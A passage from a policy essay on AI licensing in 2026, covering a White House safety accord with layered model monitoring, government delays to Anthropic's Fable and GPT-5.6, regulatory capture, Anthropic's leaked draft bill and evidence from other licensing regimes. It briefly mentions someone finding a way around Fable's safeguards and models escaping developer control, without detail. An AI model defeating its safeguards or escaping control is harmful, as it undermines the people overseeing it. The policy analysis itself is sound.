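Independence from the president would be difficult too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president can dismiss the heads of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis says the Treasury's watchdog would report to a Treasury official, and so ultimately to the president. Gadinis would prefer a private board to write the standards, as in accounting, and independent auditors to check that companies follow them.

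The June order called for a voluntary framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. On September 9 a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While the framework stayed secret, companies could hardly plan around it, and outsiders couldn't check whether the government applied it equally.

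On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft, which had joined the testing programme in May, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

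The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

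The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on the first deadlines with the companies on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

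The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Each company will choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The accord creates no new power to stop a release if an audit finds problems.

### What the American delays cost

Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, and the general release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days after its preview. These are the only directly measurable effects, and the second is uncertain because OpenAI might have staggered the release somewhat anyway. Fable also came back with stricter safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often, so some customers got a worse product than before.

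No one has published an estimate of the revenue the two companies lost. They probably kept some sales, because customers could switch to an older model. Willison's script, for example, received an error message that recommended Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Investors evidently weren't deterred. By late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. The delay could still have done harm, since a company can lose a few weeks' sales and remain very valuable.

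Sacks said the push for government approval had helped China catch up, and described Kimi K3 as the result of America "tying itself in knots". The timing makes this implausible, because Moonshot unveiled the model on July 17, five weeks after the order against Fable, and a leading model takes longer than that to develop. A long period of slow approvals might give Chinese developers a real advantage, but two delays of under three weeks could not have produced K3.

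Nobody has measured the effect on new companies either. Only two developers, both among the largest, went through the process in June, and no data would show yet whether the episode discouraged anyone from starting an AI company or persuaded an investor to put money elsewhere. The benefits are just as uncertain. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic maintains, switching Fable off would have done little to stop attackers.

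### Formal and informal permission

| | China's filing | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Required by regulation | Export licence, imposed after launch | A request |
| Published tests | Yes, but officials add their own questions | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None published | None | None |
| What the company could do to pass | Mostly known | Unclear, then negotiated | Negotiated |
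| Delay | Often months | 18 days | 13 days |

The informal American process was faster than the formal Chinese one, but much harder to plan for. If a formal review delays every model by 30 days, while an informal one stops one model in ten for 100 days and doesn't delay the rest, the informal system's average delay is only 10 days. But a hospital that builds its software on a new model can plan for a known 30-day wait more easily than for a model that might be withdrawn without warning. Such customers may keep paying for a second supplier, or stay with older models that the government has shown no interest in.

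The advantage of informality is that officials can respond to dangers nobody thought to include in the official tests. A strict list of requirements would not have helped if Fable had met all of them and someone had then found a way around its safeguards. But some published rules would probably have made the dispute less damaging. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government might not have needed export controls if it had already agreed with the industry on how to grade the severity of such workarounds.

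A formal licensing system can still be unpredictable and subject to politics. The company that failed its Chinese review did not get a clear explanation. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese regulator was holding up an application from Apple and Alibaba because of the trade war with the United States. Companies can plan around a licensing system only if the agency publishes its tests, decides by a deadline and gives reasons that a court can review.

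Congress could provide those protections and still let the government act quickly in an emergency. An order to withdraw a model could take effect at once but expire after two weeks unless the agency justified it in writing. The government might reasonably refuse to publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, but it could show them to a judge in private. Anthropic would still have had to withdraw Fable on June 12 under such a law, but it would have known what the government objected to and when it would get a decision.

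## Regulatory capture and the burden on small firms

In August 2026, two months after Anthropic lost its best models to a government order, David Sacks accused the company of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. He said it wanted to shut out its rivals, and that the rules would hurt start-ups and open models. He called the agency that would enforce the rules "a DMV for AI" (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026) and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

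### Who makes the charge

Opponents of regulation have warned of capture since the first proposals. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argued in 2023 that an agency for a single industry runs the highest risk of capture, because neither its officials nor the established firms want new inventions to disrupt them. Firms that help write the first rules can also make them expensive for competitors. Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason, recalls Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission about social media that a large company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle.

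Sacks went further in September, after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could simply agree to slow down. Sacks also told them to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

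Critics on the left worry more that a licence would protect companies from the public. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let licensed companies carry on as before without any real liability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies want immunity from laws against collusion, their own regulator, and a federal law that overrides state laws.

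Sacks expects a licence to be too hard for small firms to get, while West expects the requirements to be too lax to protect anyone. Both could be right about the same licence. In Delhi, for example, getting a driving licence took applicants time and money, yet most of those who got one without free lessons still could not drive.

### What the companies reply

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested exempting companies with revenue below around $100 million a year. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised this limit to $500 million. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or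 spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The framework also says that following the federal rules should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. On paper, this answers West's objection and Sacks's complaint about product liability, but not the complaint about antitrust law.

An exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that the thresholds spare small labs but create a "permissioned frontier", where companies that already have safety departments have a head start. Compliance costs should not be a serious obstacle at the frontier. If they were $20 million a year, they would take up 2% of a $1 billion research budget. A long wait for approval could hurt a company with that budget much more.

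The AI industry's political spending is split over regulation, which does not suggest a joint plan to bring in licensing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's money went to a group called Public First. A rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who favour lighter regulation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and so has good reason to oppose rules that burden them. But they also include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing in 2023. If licensing were an obvious way for the leading companies to shut out rivals, one would expect them to agree about it.

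### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Many safety advocates were angry, but not because the bill was too strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. It was also weaker in several ways than what Anthropic had recommended in June:

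| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a model | Evaluators who meet published standards, and perhaps hold a licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluator | Perhaps a common fund, with random assignment in high-stakes cases | The developer may pay |
| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | A court, at the Commerce Department's request |
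| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Mostly overridden |
| Changes to the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered, and perhaps new rules from the agency | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

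The draft bill forbids payments that depend on the evaluation's result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would prevent crude bribes, but evaluators would still have a financial reason to be lenient. An evaluator who earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years risks losing $20 million by writing a harsh report, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

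Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the court requirement by saying that officials could abuse a power to halt models, which the company had obvious reason to believe after the order against Fable. He also said that the draft left export controls in place, so it would not have stopped that order. He promised to revise the language on state laws and agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government can never use its power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a government has to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative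 Text*.

There is no regulator to capture yet, but the draft would create one that is easy to capture. Developers could choose lenient evaluators, and the department could neither raise the evaluators' standards nor rely on its own judgement in court. The draft would do little to shut out smaller rivals, since they could buy a lenient audit as easily as a large company could. The leak is therefore much stronger evidence for West's fear of a weak system that reassures the public than for Sacks's fear of a strict one that only Anthropic could survive.

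The draft also covers security, models that escape their developer's control, and automated AI research, in provisions that Hashim considers better than the FRONTIER Act's. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would probably have left those provisions out.

### What happens when professions license themselves

The largest body of evidence on capture comes from occupational licences, such as those for barbers, electricians and nurses. The legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth found in 2017 that state laws give working members of the profession a majority on 85% of licensing boards. These boards decide how much training newcomers need, and their members profit if few people enter the profession.

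*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports a survey of American workers in which 29% needed a government licence to do their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers. Government certification, which gives workers a title but does not stop others from doing the job, had a much smaller effect on pay. This suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping other workers out. But licensed workers may be more skilled in ways the survey did not record, so the 18% probably isn't all due to licensing.

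Higher pay might also reflect better work. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They estimated that licensing reduces an occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what it costs them, by about 12%. Customers valued the work more when workers had licences, which offset about 80% of the price increase.

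Workers bore 70% of the loss, and their higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. This doesn't fit a simple account of capture, in which licensing benefits the workers it covers. The biggest gains probably go to people already in the trade when the requirement takes effect, since states often exempt them from the new training. An AI law that exempted existing models from testing would similarly favour established developers.

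The study covers occupations on which states disagree, so it provides little evidence about surgeons, who are licensed in every state, or pilots, who are licensed federally. Its finding about the composition of the boards may be more useful for AI. A watchdog that the industry funds and helps to run, like the one the Treasury designed in July, could end up resembling a barber licensing board made up of barbers.

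### Regulators who join the industry

Critics often treat officials' later jobs in industry as evidence of capture. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the FDA, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

This shows that reviewers move from the agency to the industry, but not that they did anything wrong. Drug companies need people who understand clinical trials, and few understand them better than former FDA reviewers. Bien and Prasad did not examine whether those 15 had been more lenient than their colleagues or had favoured their future employers.

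In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) looked for favouritism among patent examiners and found that they granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring, and the resulting patents received fewer citations. Expertise would not explain this pattern, because an examiner's knowledge does not depend on which firms are hiring.

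Other officials seem to impress future employers by being tough. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers who had prosecuted accounting fraud for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later left for private law firms had generally been more aggressive than the others, although some who joined firms that defend clients against the Commission showed signs of leniency. Unlike a patent examiner, who gains little from being known for rejecting applications, a lawyer can show skill by winning cases. A model evaluator might be more like the lawyer, since AI companies want to hire people who can find flaws in their models.

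One test of regulatory capture is whether an official treats a likely future employer differently from a similar applicant. Another is whether managers overrule their own technical staff in a company's favour, as House investigators found at the FAA before and after the 737 MAX crashes. The number of officials who move between the regulator and the industry is a poor measure by comparison.

### How AI companies influence policy

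The evidence on AI itself is thinner. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry shapes policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information.

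The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. They were much less concerned about rules that are too strict for small firms. The interviews record the opinions of a small group, so they can't show how often companies succeed at capture, and they can't easily distinguish capture from good advice. If a company persuades a senator that a rule is unworkable, the company may be protecting its profits, the rule may really be unworkable, or both may be true.

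Developers' control of information is probably the most serious of these problems for a licensing agency. A developer that runs its own tests can choose which results to emphasise, as Cruise employees did when they met the DMV. Officials do not have to rely on the developer's account if they can test the system themselves.

### What fixed costs do to small firms

Even an honest agency can favour large firms, because much of the cost of following a rule is the same whatever a firm's size. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, but accepts that the rules limit the number somewhat and are easier for chains to follow. Modest fixed costs therefore need not destroy competition, though the figure doesn't include restaurants that never opened because of the rules.

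Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have had a much larger effect after it came into force in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. It estimated that in the long run, people would use apps about a third less and get about a third less benefit from them, not counting the value of better privacy.

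Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in new apps matters more. The law applied to almost the whole market at once, which left no similar group of apps to compare with. If Google changed its store policies in the same period, those changes may explain some of the effect.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helped some large firms in the short run. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) looks at the outside companies that supply websites with advertising and other services. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market had become 17% more concentrated, partly because Google lost less business than its smaller rivals. By the end of the year, websites were using about as many suppliers as before.

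*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies the many extra duties that French companies take on when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. Larger firms are generally more likely to innovate, but the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below the limit. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the limit also responded with less innovation than other firms did, because growing would bring the cost of the extra duties. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by more than 5%, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than radical inventions.

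The privacy law and the French labour rules don't regulate product safety, so the size of their effects is weak evidence about AI licensing. The privacy law also covered millions of tiny developers, whereas a frontier licence might cover fewer than ten companies. Rogers found that small firms developed more new technology after the FDA relaxed its rules for their medical devices. This finding is more relevant, and it suggests that fixed costs matter for safety rules too.

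### Estimates for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets safety and other requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, and people argued about its cost for years before it became law in 2024. The cost estimates differ greatly, and people with very different interests paid for them.

The European Commission, which had proposed the law, paid for a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies. The Commission used it to estimate that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. But a company without a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would also need to set one up. The study estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance.

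The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from large technology companies, estimated in 2021 that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a firm with €10 million in annual sales could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. At a 10% profit margin, that is 40% of the firm's annual profit, but it would be 0.4% for a firm with the same margin and a hundred times the sales.

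The two sides mostly agreed on the cost of each task, because the Center took its figures from the Commission's study, but they disagreed about how many firms would have to pay. The Commission's researchers objected that the Center had applied the highest possible cost to all spending on AI, although most systems would not count as high-risk and many firms already had quality management systems. This is a good objection to the €31 billion figure, but it doesn't apply to a small firm that makes a high-risk product and has no quality management system.

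In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and several European AI associations, whose members would have to follow the EU AI Act, surveyed 113 start-ups. Between a third and a half of them expected their own systems to count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% for all AI systems. About 16%, or 18 companies, said they might stop developing AI or leave the EU, though their answers didn't commit them to doing either. All these figures are forecasts, and it will be more useful to compare the costs firms expected with what they eventually pay.

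### Remedies

Exempting small developers is the easiest remedy, and nearly every serious proposal for frontier AI does it. The French study shows the danger of a sudden jump in compliance costs at the size limit. Suppose the rules cost $20 million a year to follow and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $499 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin would need about $100 million more in sales to cover the cost of crossing the limit. The same $20 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $65 billion in August 2026. Congress could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties, starting with simple registration and requiring full testing later.

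Exemptions based on a developer's finances can also let dangerous models go untested. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt, however capable its model was. It would be safer to require testing based on what a model can do, and use revenue only to set how much the developer pays.

A licensing agency's fees should not depend on whether it grants the license. The FDA charges drug companies the same fee whether or not it approves the drug, and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Private evaluators need stronger protection from pressure to approve, because a developer can replace them. Paying them from a common fund and assigning them to developers by lottery, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove most of their reason to please the developer. Anthropic suggested both measures in June, and Congress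 could put them back into the bill.

Limits on officials taking jobs at the companies they regulate are harder to get right. The evidence on patent examiners supports stopping officials from joining a company soon after deciding its application. But only about half a dozen companies make frontier models, so an evaluator who had handled applications from all of them could not take a job at any. Many good engineers would then refuse to work for the government, which already pays them far less than the companies would. A ban of about a year, with pay, might be a reasonable compromise. The agency could also take an official off a company's case as soon as the official discusses a job with that company.

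If the agency published its decisions, along with the main test results and the time each application took, outsiders could check whether it treats similar applicants alike. With so few applicants, though, statistics would reveal only gross favouritism, and outsiders would have to read the individual decisions to find subtler cases. If an agency approved nine of ten models from established developers and seven of ten from newcomers, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time.

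Deadlines for the agency's decisions would also help newcomers, provided the agency publishes every extension it gives itself for a difficult case. Anyone could then check whether most of the extensions were for newcomers' applications.
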